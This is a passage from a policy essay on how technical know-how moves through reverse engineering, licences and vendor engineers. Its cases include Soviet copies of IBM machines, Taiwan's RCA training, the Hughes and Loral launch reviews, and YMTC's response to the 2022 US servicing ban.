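Taking a chip apart can still confirm which approach worked, as the Bucy task force conceded. In 2007 Intel replaced the usual insulating layer in its transistors with one containing hafnium. Any competent laboratory could confirm the hafnium in a processor bought in a shop, but TSMC took about four more years to put a similar layer into mass production.

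A laboratory needs only a few chips for reverse engineering, so limiting how many a country can buy does almost nothing to stop it. To prevent it, a government would have to keep every sample away from the buyer, including smuggled ones. Suppliers can seal components in a material that destroys them when someone opens them, but the technical experts OTA consulted thought such measures were expensive and rarely, if ever, infallible.

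### The Soviet copies

The Soviet Union began copying American integrated circuits in the early 1960s, according to Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022). A Soviet engineer came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with one of Texas Instruments' first integrated circuits, and the minister in charge of electronics gave his staff three months to copy it exactly.

Taking the chip apart was a reasonable way to start, since it had so few transistors that engineers could work out what each one did. Soviet factories later copied whole families of American chips, including Intel's 8080 processor of 1974, which they were making by about the end of the 1970s. But each generation was harder to manufacture than the last. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the CIA expected the Soviet bloc to step up its efforts to acquire complete microelectronics processes and equipment from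 the West. Evidently, two decades of studying finished chips had not given Soviet factories those processes or that equipment.

The Soviet copying of IBM's computers is better documented. The Soviet Union was one of the few countries that had built working electronic computers by the early 1950s, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. But in the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to base a new family of computers on the IBM System/360, a range of compatible machines that IBM had started to deliver in 1965. Soviet and East European factories shared the work on seven models, called the Unified System, or Ryad. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, describes the family as "effectively a reverse engineering" of the 360 and as backward by the Western and Japanese standards of the time.

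The Soviet bloc mainly copied the 360's architecture, meaning the instructions that a program can use and what each one does. IBM had to explain these to its customers so that they could write programs. A computer that follows the same instructions can run the same programs even if its circuits are different. OTA noted that the Soviet Union could therefore use IBM's operating system with only minor changes. A CIA assessment found that IBM's technical information, both public and proprietary, helped the Ryad developers more than acquiring and studying IBM's machines did.

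The developers could learn from codified knowledge what the machine had to do, but they still had to build it. The planners had chosen IBM's design partly to save time, yet CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* describes the effort as in serious trouble and at least three years behind schedule. According to OTA, serial production began in 1972, seven years after IBM first delivered the 360. By then, IBM had announced the 360's successor.

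The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) still put the American lead at three years or more for internal memory and more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage. The longer lead in storage makes sense because disk drives depend on precise mechanical manufacture. The reading head has to float less than a thousandth of a millimetre above a spinning disk, and a factory can't learn to achieve that reliably from a manual.

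Several of the reasons the CIA analysts gave for the lag had little to do with American secrecy. Soviet factories put production quotas ahead of quality, and their managers gained little by taking risks on new technology. Design institutes worked separately from the factories, so engineers sometimes had to redesign products that the factories couldn't make. Better samples would not have solved these problems.

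Copying also rarely closes a gap because the copier's lag is the age of the product when the copier gets it plus the time needed to copy it. OTA reported that around 1960 the Soviet chemical industry took six or seven years to import and absorb technology that was already three or four years old, which left it about ten years behind. To catch up, a copier has to bring out each new generation faster than the inventor does, and copying does not by itself make it faster. OTA found that the Soviet Union trailed by six years in the first generation of computers, four in the second and seven in the third. If chips double in capacity every two years, a copier seven years behind makes chips with about an eleventh of the capacity of the leader's.

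Copying may not even have saved the Soviet Union time. OTA judged the BESM-6, a Soviet design, to be four years behind its closest IBM equivalent, and the copied Ryad computers to be six to eight years behind theirs. These comparisons are rough, and the Ryad was the more ambitious project, with several models and factories in several countries. Copying also gave the Soviet bloc a large stock of ready-made software. But the CIA assessment pointed out that the bloc would have to keep its future computers compatible with IBM's architecture, so it had tied itself to the choices of a company from which it bought very little.

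### Machines that raise output at once

A buyer can benefit from a production machine without ever learning to copy it. The best-known example is the sale of American precision grinders to the Soviet Union. Bryant, a Vermont company, made machines for grinding the tiny ball bearings used in gyroscopes. A missile's guidance system uses gyroscopes to track which way the missile is pointing. Rough bearings make the gyroscopes drift, so the missile lands farther from its target.

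The United States blocked an earlier sale of Bryant's grinders to the Soviet Union in 1961 but licensed one in 1972. By then relations had improved, and Washington and its allies were also approving exports of car and semiconductor factories, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, says the Soviet Union eventually imported 164 of the machines and calls them critical to the guidance of its missiles.

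Critics alleged that the grinders gave the Soviet Union a capability it would not otherwise have had at the time to make MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. OTA reported the allegation but did not endorse it. The critics' argument was reasonable, because the Soviet Union still wanted Bryant's machines 11 years after the first refusal, which suggests that it had not found or built anything as good. OTA also noted that Soviet engineers had great difficulty copying Western grinding technology.

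The timing weakens the critics' case, however. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, dates the first Soviet deployment of a MIRVed missile to 1974. Engineers design a guidance system years before a missile enters service, so the first Soviet MIRVs could hardly have depended on grinders licensed in 1972. The grinders are more likely to have helped with the buildup that followed, when the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

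Even then, the Soviet military did not need many bearings. At six warheads a missile, 500 warheads a year would take about 83 missiles. If each guidance system used a dozen precision bearings, the military needed about 1,000 a year. A factory whose old grinders produced only one good bearing in 100 could have made 100,000 and picked out the best. That would have been wasteful, but OTA noted that the Soviet military had first call on people and equipment. The imported grinders probably made good bearings cheaper and more consistent, and perhaps made later missiles more accurate, but they probably weren't the reason Soviet MIRVs existed.

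The dispute is about what the grinders produced, and neither side's argument depends on Soviet engineers having learned to build one. The grinders fit the Bucy task force's description of keystone equipment.

### Why owning a jet engine was not enough

China has had foreign military jet engines to study for half a century. In 1975 Britain sold it a licence to build the Rolls-Royce Spey, with drawings and training, and Chinese-built engines passed their tests around 1980. China did not make the engine in quantity from its own parts until the early 2000s, and in about 2001 it was still buying used Speys from Britain. The Bucy task force ranked a licence with teaching second among ways to transfer know-how, so China had far more help than a buyer gets from a finished engine.

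In the 1980s China bought CFM56 airliner engines, whose core General Electric had developed for an American bomber. In the 1990s it bought Russian fighters with AL-31 engines. Western analysts generally think that China drew on these engines for its own WS-10, which it began to develop in the late 1980s. Early versions were unreliable, and China kept putting Russian engines in its J-10 and J-20 fighters until around 2020. In *Buy, Build, or Steal* (2011), a study for the US National Defense University, Phillip Saunders and Joshua Wiseman identified engines as a persistent weakness of China's military aircraft industry.

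A buyer who takes a turbine blade apart learns little about how to make one. The blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and survive because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them. In the best engines each blade is a single crystal, because hot metal tends to fail at the boundaries between crystals. An engineer who cuts a blade open can measure the alloy, the channels and the crystal, but can't tell how fast the foundry cooled it, what the mould was made of, or how many blades the foundry threw away. The only way to find out whether a copy lasts is to run it for hundreds or thousands of hours.

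China needed more than stolen or purchased designs to build its own fighter engines, which is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's argument about complex weapons. But by the early 2020s Chinese fighters were flying with Chinese engines, so the case is better evidence about how long copying takes than about whether it is possible.

### Simple centrifuges

Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, are the strongest evidence on the other side. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Thousands of centrifuges in sequence repeat this until the uranium is rich enough.

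Governments have controlled exports of centrifuge technology for decades. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, reviewed the history of national programmes and found that many states had built basic centrifuges with little or no foreign help, often with small teams and modest resources. He concluded that export controls are a weak barrier to a state that is satisfied with a simple centrifuge.

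One episode that led to the simple design shows how much know-how a single person can carry. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe helped develop a centrifuge while the Soviet Union held him after the Second World War. He left in 1956 without his notes and rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. His published report then gave other countries a good description of a working centrifuge.

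Libya, by contrast, bought designs and many parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had not enriched any uranium when it gave up the programme in 2003. It had more hardware than many of the countries Kemp studied had started with, but too few people who could use it.

Kemp's finding does not easily apply to advanced chips. A basic centrifuge has few moving parts, and a small team can build one and test it on a bench. A state can also make up for poor centrifuges by building more of them, but building more chip factories does not help if none of them can align a chip's layers.

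### China's lithography machines

China's attempt to build an EUV lithography machine is a much harder test. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, but Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The report relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

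According to them, former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse engineering ASML's machines, which would have been nearly impossible without their knowledge of the technology. The project recruited recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, some of whom worked under false names. It took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates also take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and those who reassemble a component earn a bonus. The graduates are learning by taking the product apart, but they work beside people who already knew what the parts were for.

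The hardest part is the optics. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of it, so after 11 reflections about 2 per cent is left to reach the chip. If a copier's mirrors reflected 60 per cent, only about 0.4 per cent would be left, less than a fifth as much. The German company Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, needs months to produce some of its mirrors. The people who spoke to Reuters said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers could not get optics like these.

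The light source is weak too. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype and said that 90 per cent of its parts were made in China (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's first machines for mass production used about 250 watts, so each exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long. The company expects to reach mass production in three to five years.

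Forecasts for a complete machine vary widely, partly because people are forecasting different things. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), South Korean experts doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought China might be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that controls were pointless.

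The Korean news article *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (Kwon, 2026) reports that Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, called 15 years a reasonable estimate of how long China will take to catch up with ASML in EUV. ASML took about as long from the stage that an analyst compares China's to in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, since its customers first sold chips made with EUV in 2019. But China should be able to move faster than ASML did, because it knows that the method works, can hire people who have used it and can study the parts. Rohmund also argued that tighter controls would only speed up Chinese innovation, though he has an interest in saying so because Zeiss would sell more optics under looser controls.

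China is further along with immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns. In July 2026 the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna began producing them, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. Days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five and that chip factories were testing them.

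These numbers are small beside ASML's output of about 130 machines a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Reuters's source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is different from making machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Even so, production began earlier than some people had expected. In June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s (*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). Five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right, but 20 in 2027 would make it look too cautious.

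### What separated the copies that worked

Whether a buyer can learn to make a product this way depends partly on how good the copy has to be. A weak centrifuge is still useful, whereas a fighter engine that fails without warning can kill the pilot. Lithography machines fall between the two. A commercial chipmaker would not buy a slow, unreliable machine while ASML sold better ones, but a government that wants some advanced chips at almost any price might run ten slow machines where TSMC runs one. The JP Morgan test may therefore be too strict for judging how soon China could supply its own military and AI companies. Even for those buyers, a machine below a certain precision would be useless because it produces no working chips.

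How quickly the copier finds its mistakes also matters. An engineer can try a new centrifuge bearing and see the result the same day. A wafer of advanced chips takes about three months to pass through a factory, so a team that had to wait for finished chips could make only about four attempts a year. Chipmakers get results sooner by running test wafers through only a few steps, but they have to know which steps to test. Experienced people are most useful here because they can rule out many settings without trying them.

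Hiring foreign experts costs much less than buying the equipment. China has offered semiconductor experts from abroad signing bonuses of about $420,000 to $700,000, according to Reuters. Bonuses for a hundred recruits at the top of that range would total $70 million, while one ASML EUV machine costs around $250 million. But the Soviet computer industry had both money and capable designers, and it still didn't catch up with IBM. It was trying to match products that changed every few years, and its factories gained little from improving. By contrast, a state that wanted a basic centrifuge in 1990 could aim for a design that had hardly needed to change since 1960.

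Governments find experienced people harder to control than machines. ASML employees sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy laws limit how closely the company can track them after they leave. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents that Reuters cited, continues to work in Beijing with the Chinese government's support.

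## What a supplier's engineers leave behind

The engineers who helped build the Shenzhen prototype had already left ASML, but most engineers who take know-how abroad keep their jobs and go for weeks or years to train a customer, investigate a fault or keep machines running. How much their hosts have learned is easier to judge once the visitors leave, because until then the product depends on both groups. Taiwan's chipmakers, China's rocket builders and China's chip factories each relied on engineers from American companies for a time and then had to carry on without them.

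### Taiwan's engineers at RCA

In the early 1970s Taiwan assembled electronics for foreign companies but had no chip industry of its own. Its economics minister, Y. S. Sun, planned one with Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, the two men decided that Taiwan would have to get the technology from the United States. Sun gave the job to the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government laboratory that opened in 1973. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* reports that ITRI signed a licence with RCA in 1976 and that Sun agreed to spend $10 million on the deal.

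In the Computer History Museum's oral history *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012), Robert Tsao, who worked on the project, said ITRI chose RCA from 14 candidates for its strength in CMOS, a kind of circuit that uses little power. RCA's process made features 7 micrometres wide, according to *ITRI transfers FRAM and SOT-MRAM processes to local IC companies* (2020). Other companies already had more advanced processes.

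ITRI recruited more than 30 young engineers and sent a first group of 19 to the United States in April 1976. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) reports that they trained at four RCA sites in mask design, wafer manufacturing, testing and packaging. (A mask is the stencil that carries a chip's pattern.) These subjects cover almost every step from a drawing to a finished chip. The course lasted a year, but Tsao, whose subject was planning, stayed only two months. He brought home RCA's complete rules for production planning and logistics, which he said UMC and other Taiwanese chip companies basically went on to follow.

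The trainees also wrote down some of what they had learned beside RCA's staff, in a form that later workers could follow without going to America. Chintay Shih, one of the group, told Taiwan Today that he wanted to "absorb as much of RCA's technology as I could" and convert it into standard operating procedures.

RCA would guarantee the results only if ITRI bought the same machines that RCA used. This condition nearly ended the project, because Taiwanese law required public bidding for large purchases. Tsao visited the national audit office every week to ask for an exception. He finally bought the machines through a legal loophole, and the government investigated him for almost a year. The condition was reasonable for RCA, whose engineers could not promise that recipes that worked on its own machines would work on others.

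ITRI's demonstration factory started production at the end of 1977, making chips for electronic watches and musical greeting cards. Tsao's interviewer had heard that RCA guaranteed a yield of only 17 per cent working chips, and Tsao did not dispute it. The factory reached 70 per cent or more within months. Asterisk puts the yield in RCA's own factories at 50 per cent.

People often tell this as a story of pupils who beat their teachers, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Defects fall more or less at random on a wafer, so a bigger chip is more likely to catch one. If there are D defects per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that escape them is roughly

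yield = e^(−A × D)

ITRI made a few simple products, and if RCA's average chip was twice as large, that alone would account for the gap between their yields. With five defects per square centimetre, about 70 per cent of 7-square-millimetre chips would work, but only about 50 per cent of 14-square-millimetre ones. Tsao credited new equipment, a low initial target and unusually able staff, some with doctorates from Princeton, whose talents he thought were almost wasted on manufacturing. The factory's yield is still good evidence that the trainees had learned to make chips, since they were running it themselves on a different continent from RCA.

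### What grew from the demonstration plant

ITRI founded United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), Taiwan's first semiconductor company, in 1980. According to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?*, the demonstration factory itself became UMC. Tsao, who took over as UMC's general manager in 1982, recalled instead that ITRI kept the factory and competed with UMC. He said UMC got its technology from ITRI in pieces and gave the government 15 per cent of its shares in return.

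UMC had its first success in 1983, when Taiwan's exports of telephones jumped from 4 million to 24 million. The phones needed a dialling chip, and UMC could supply it when American and Japanese suppliers could not make enough. When telephone exports collapsed, UMC had almost no work for nearly half a year, and it then broadened its range. RCA's course had taught UMC's engineers to make chips, but they had to find out for themselves which chips would sell.

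Meanwhile ITRI spent five years and $100 million building a second factory, which it leased to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) when the company opened in 1987. By Tsao's count, 500 to 600 trained people moved with the factory. Tsao is partly complaining that the government favoured his rival, so his figures for the subsidy deserve some caution, but the transfer of staff matters more here than the subsidy. In eleven years, a group of about 30 trainees had grown into a workforce large enough to start the company that now makes most of the world's advanced chips.

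ITRI also kept shrinking RCA's process, and passed each finer version to a local company once it was ready for commercial use. This is the best sign that the training lasted, and it resembles how China's Soviet-trained steel plants moved on to newer methods. General Electric bought RCA in 1986, but Taiwan's chip industry did not suffer.

Taiwan also got semiconductor know-how from sources other than RCA. Some of the trainees already lived in the United States and had American doctorates. Taiwan's government also took advice from a group of semiconductor executives that included a former head of Texas Instruments. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, had worked at Texas Instruments for about 25 years and hired former colleagues to run TSMC. The Dutch company Philips supplied TSMC with more process technology. Without the RCA contract, Taiwan might have reached the same point through these other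 people, but probably later, because the contract gave them a factory to work in.

Licences with extensive teaching came second on the Bucy task force's list, and Taiwan's experience supports that ranking. At first sight, China's experience with the Spey jet engine does not, since that licence also came with training and China still needed about 25 years. One difference is that ITRI could buy everything it needed, including RCA's machines, from suppliers who would sell to anyone, whereas China had to learn to make the Spey's blades and alloys at home. Another is that engineers can test finished watch chips in moments and throw away the bad ones.

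The Taiwanese engineers learned to run chipmaking machines but not to build them. TSMC still buys its lithography machines from ASML. Nobody in Taiwan seems to have regarded this as a failure of the RCA deal, because the government wanted a chip industry and could rely on foreign toolmakers to supply it. A government that expects to lose access to foreign tools would judge the same training differently.

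### The satellite makers and the Long March

When Chinese rockets launched American satellites, the customers taught the Chinese engineers. From 1990 China sold launches to companies whose satellites came from American makers such as Hughes and Loral. The United States required security measures to keep Chinese engineers away from the satellites, so China was not supposed to learn anything from the hardware. But several rockets failed, and the satellite makers wanted to know why.

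A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, investigated what they had told China. In December 1998 the committee unanimously approved a classified report, which concluded that China's acquisitions of technology over 20 years had harmed American security (Congressional Research Service, 2001). It published most of the report in May 1999.

The Long March 2E rocket failed in December 1992 and January 1995 while carrying satellites made by Hughes. Both times Hughes blamed the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite on the way up and then splits open. According to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, the lessons Chinese engineers learned from the 1995 investigation apply directly to fairings on other rockets, including those that launch Chinese military satellites. The committee found that the information went beyond what Hughes's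 export licences allowed.

Hughes replied that American officials had cleared its 1993 disclosures in advance. Neither Hughes nor the government had kept records to fully support this. In 1995 the Commerce Department did approve the release of data to China. So some of the know-how left with an official's consent, and the dispute was partly about which officials should have been asked.

Loral's case began on 15 February 1996, when a Long March 3B carrying the Intelsat 708 satellite crashed seconds after lift-off. Chinese investigators traced the crash to the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that holds the gyroscopes. Wah Lim, a senior vice president of Loral, then chaired a committee to review their work. According to the House Select Committee, he recruited six engineers from Loral and Hughes, one from Daimler-Benz, and retired specialists who had worked for Intelsat,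 British Aerospace or General Dynamics.

The reviewers met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing, and the Chinese side presented design details of the unit. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of it, but the reviewers thought this did not fit all the flight data and wanted them to look at another part as well. Loral sent the Chinese a preliminary report before the US government had approved it. The Chinese launch company later revised its findings and blamed the part the reviewers had pointed to.

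Loral had its own reason to help. Its Mabuhay satellite was due to launch next on the same type of rocket, according to the House Select Committee's *Technical Aspects of Technology Transfer During the Loral Failure Investigation*, and the insurers of another satellite wanted assurance that the rocket was safe. AI chip suppliers have a similar incentive, since a customer's failures can cost them sales, but it is much weaker than that of a company whose satellite rides on someone else's rocket.

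### How much China gained

The Americans told China that its fairing was too weak and that its explanation of the guidance failure did not account for all the data. This advice would fit in a short report, but giving it required experience investigating many failures. The Chinese engineers could act on it at once because they had been building rockets for decades. A country with no rocket industry would have gained almost nothing from the same meetings.

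Critics thought the Cox committee had exaggerated China's gain. China's government published a rebuttal in July 1999, and FAS's *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999) reproduces its chapter on the launch failures, which disputes the claim that China stole missile technology through the investigations. China had an obvious interest in denying this, so a stronger criticism is the assessment that scholars at Stanford University published in December 1999. It found errors of fact in the Cox report and judged that many of its conclusions went beyond the evidence. The critics also had good technical reasons to doubt the link to missiles. A missile with one warhead doesn't need the large fairing that a satellite does, and its guidance unit has to meet different requirements from a satellite launcher's. On the other side, the Congressional Research Service noted that at least three classified studies,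 whose reasoning outsiders cannot check, had reportedly found harm to national security.

In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement, including $6 million to improve its own compliance. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million. The penalties were for sharing technical information without the right licences. The government did not have to show that any Chinese missile flew better as a result, so the settlements do not establish whether the information helped.

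Chinese rockets did become more reliable. Long March rockets failed repeatedly between 1992 and August 1996. They then flew about 75 times in a row without a failure, until 2009. If the chance of failure had stayed at 10 per cent per launch, the probability of such a run would have been about 1 in 2,700.

It is much less clear that the Americans caused this improvement. The Long March 2E, the rocket whose fairing Hughes had studied, flew for the last time in 1995. The August 1996 failure came after Loral's review and had a different cause, in a rocket engine. China's space industry also overhauled its quality rules after the 1996 failures, with stricter testing and clearer responsibility for each part. I would guess that the American advice saved China some months and perhaps a rocket or two, and that most of the later improvement was China's own work. The reviewers may also have taught something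 more general that would not show up in a launch record, which is how to test a first explanation against all the data before accepting it.

Congress moved the licensing of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective 15 March 1999, and American satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets. China lost customers but kept launching, so whatever its engineers had learned by then, they did not depend on visiting American engineers.

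### What a toolmaker's field engineer does

Chip factories have much more regular contact with their suppliers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the main American makers of chipmaking tools, keep field engineers at or near their customers' factories all year. The engineers' work is easiest to follow on one machine, such as a plasma etcher, which cuts holes and trenches into a wafer.

The etcher arrives in crates. Field engineers assemble it, connect the gases, vacuum pumps, power and cooling, and etch test wafers until the holes meet specification and the factory accepts the machine. During production, the plasma slowly wears away the inside of the chamber as well as etching the wafers, so every few thousand wafers someone has to open the chamber, replace the worn parts, clean the walls and run dummy wafers until the results are stable again. A factory may have dozens of identical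 etchers, but two rarely behave identically, so someone also has to adjust each one until they match. When the factory introduces a new chip, the supplier's process specialists may help find the right mixture of gas, pressure and power.

The factory's own technicians usually learn the regular cleaning first, because it is frequent enough to practise. They call the supplier about rare faults, which may be new to them but familiar to a field engineer who has seen them at five other factories. A factory can therefore learn a great deal from the supplier's engineers and still need them for the hardest repairs.

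Cleaning and repairing an etcher doesn't teach anyone to build one. The technician learns which part wears out and how that affects the etched holes. The company that makes the part knows what it is made of and why, but the technician receives only a finished replacement.

### October 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) of Wuhan, which local government and state funds set up in 2016, is China's largest maker of NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones, computers and data centres. It stacks memory cells in layers and has to etch narrow holes through the whole stack. In a 128-layer chip, a hole may be 60 times as deep as it is wide. YMTC began mass-producing such chips in 2021, using many American tools.

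On 7 October 2022 the United States announced rules that ended American servicing at advanced Chinese chip factories. Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* reported that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA began withdrawing their engineers from Chinese factories on 12 October. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that all three were pulling staff out of YMTC or preparing to. According to S&P Global, Lam asked its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and KLA stopped servicing production lines for advanced chips. Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in sales that quarter, roughly 6 per cent of the total.

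YMTC also lost people of its own. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions* (2022), drawing on the Financial Times, said that YMTC let a number of core employees with US citizenship resign. Some of them had reportedly been central to its breakthroughs in memory, according to Benzinga's summary of the same reporting. Simon Yang, its long-serving chief executive, who held an American passport, had stepped down shortly before. American staff also left ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, according to IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector*.

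Two kinds of know-how left YMTC at once. The field engineers knew the tools, while the employees knew YMTC's own process and had probably already taught it to many colleagues. The field engineers had less reason to teach what they knew.

Many people expected this to hurt badly. Evertiq reported that the research firm IDTechEx believed advanced chips could not be made without support from the suppliers' skilled engineers. TrendForce wrote in a headline that YMTC's efforts to catch up might fizzle if Washington went further. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* was more careful, reporting that YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could, but that nobody knew whether its engineers could install and repair them. In December 2022 Washington did go further, adding YMTC to the Entity List of companies that exporters need a licence to sell to.

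### YMTC four years later

YMTC has kept growing. Reuters reported in April 2026 that it had 11.8 per cent of the world NAND market in 2025, and that analysts considered its latest design as good as Samsung's. A Korean news article, *中 YMTC, 낸드 물량서 'SK하이닉스' 앞지르나…'청주 19조'로 맞선다* (권, 2026), gives newer figures from the research firm Counterpoint. YMTC shipped about 50 per cent more NAND in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the fastest growth among the six main makers. Its share of NAND shipments rose from 12 to 16 per cent, which made it third in the world.

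YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue, with 13 per cent. Samsung had 24 per cent of the memory shipped and 28 per cent of the revenue, so YMTC earned about 30 per cent less per unit of memory than Samsung did. According to the article, YMTC is weak in the expensive storage drives that AI servers use. That could reflect quality, but big customers outside China also have political reasons to avoid YMTC.

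CXMT has also done well. Li (2026), in *China memory catch-up broadens*, reported in August that CXMT was mass-producing chips with high-k materials, which leading DRAM makers use to reduce leakage, and planned to make more of the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. SMIC is having a harder time, but it lacks EUV machines as well as American service, so its troubles are weak evidence about the importance of field engineers.

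An etch chamber needs routine maintenance every few weeks. If YMTC's staff had been unable to do it, output would have fallen within months instead of growing for years, so they must have found a way. There are several possible explanations, and published figures don't show which is right.

YMTC's technicians may have learned enough from years of working beside the suppliers' staff, or they may have had other help. The allied companies that McGuire mentioned to Congress still had staff in advanced Chinese chip factories in 2025. Many of the American companies' service engineers in China were Chinese nationals, who stayed in the country when their employers stopped serving YMTC and were free to look for other jobs. YMTC could also replace some American machines with Chinese ones, whose makers would send engineers.

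The last of these has clearly happened. The figures for China as a whole come from Wang (2026), *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, and those for YMTC's new factories come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

| Where | Chinese-made share of equipment |
|---|---|
| Chip factories in China, 2024 | About 25% |
| Chip factories in China, 2025 | About 35% |
| YMTC's third factory, due to start in late 2026 | More than 50% |
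| YMTC's fourth factory, due to start construction in 2027 | 60 to 70% (plan) |

The Chinese tools in YMTC's third factory include critical ones for stacking layers. The rise in Chinese tools is partly due to policy. New Chinese chip factories must meet an unwritten requirement to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. YMTC might have chosen more foreign tools if both governments had let it.

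The change has affected American toolmakers. Fortune (2025) reported that Applied Materials' revenue from China fell by 25 per cent in one quarter, to $2.2 billion, and that China's share of its revenue dropped from 45 to 31 per cent in a year. Some fall was likely anyway, because Chinese customers had earlier bought unusually large amounts of equipment for fear of new controls.

### Where China's toolmakers learned

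The history of the main Chinese etcher maker, Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), suggests that the knowledge of how to build etchers reached China through an engineer's career rather than through American field engineers. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, had designed etchers for a living and spent about two decades in Silicon Valley, including at Lam and Applied Materials, before he started the company in Shanghai in 2004. Reuters reported that AMEC has worked more closely with YMTC since the Entity List decision, but it was selling etchers to leading chipmakers well before 2022, long before any supplier withdrew a service team.

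YMTC's engineers know what a good hole looks like, how a bad one ruins a chip, and how Lam's machines behave over thousands of wafers. AMEC needs that knowledge to improve its own machines. Von Hippel and Tyre observed the same kind of exchange between the users and makers of circuit-board machines, and it works better when they are close to each other. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that AMEC is opening a research centre near YMTC's factories in Wuhan. DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026) reports that 17 semiconductor companies have signed projects there, worth more than 6 billion yuan (over $800 million).

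If a visiting American engineer once explained to a YMTC technician why holes bend near the bottom of a stack, that explanation may now be helping AMEC. It was given as know-how for using a tool, and it becomes useful for building one only when the user shares it with a toolmaker. The withdrawal gave YMTC a reason to have those conversations with AMEC instead of Lam. How much YMTC has passed on is unknown and would be very hard to trace.

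China has made more progress with some types of machine than others. Chinese companies supply much of YMTC's equipment for cleaning and polishing wafers, but YMTC still needs foreign suppliers for lithography and inspection, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), a Brazilian account of Reuters' reporting. KLA dominates the market for inspection machines, which find defects a few nanometres across. DIGITIMES's *YMTC to pilot fully China-made NAND line in 2025* reported that YMTC was preparing to test a production line built entirely with Chinese tools that year. A year later YMTC was still planning to buy 30 to 40 per cent of its next factory's equipment abroad, so it presumably did not conclude from the trial that it could do without foreign machines.

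YMTC's technicians have worked with lithography and inspection tools for as long as with etchers, and have presumably learned to run them equally well. That skill has kept the existing factories running, but it has not given China replacements for the machines. When a machine develops a fault the staff have never seen, YMTC still needs help from a company that knows how it was built.

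## What vendor support adds for a buyer of AI chips

Chip factories need their suppliers' engineers mainly to keep machines running, while a company that trains AI models wants such engineers mostly to help it get more computing out of its chips. The best-known case is Nvidia's help to DeepSeek, whose cheaply trained models unsettled investors in early 2025. John Moolenaar's 28 January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew on records that his committee, the House Select Committee on China, had obtained from Nvidia.

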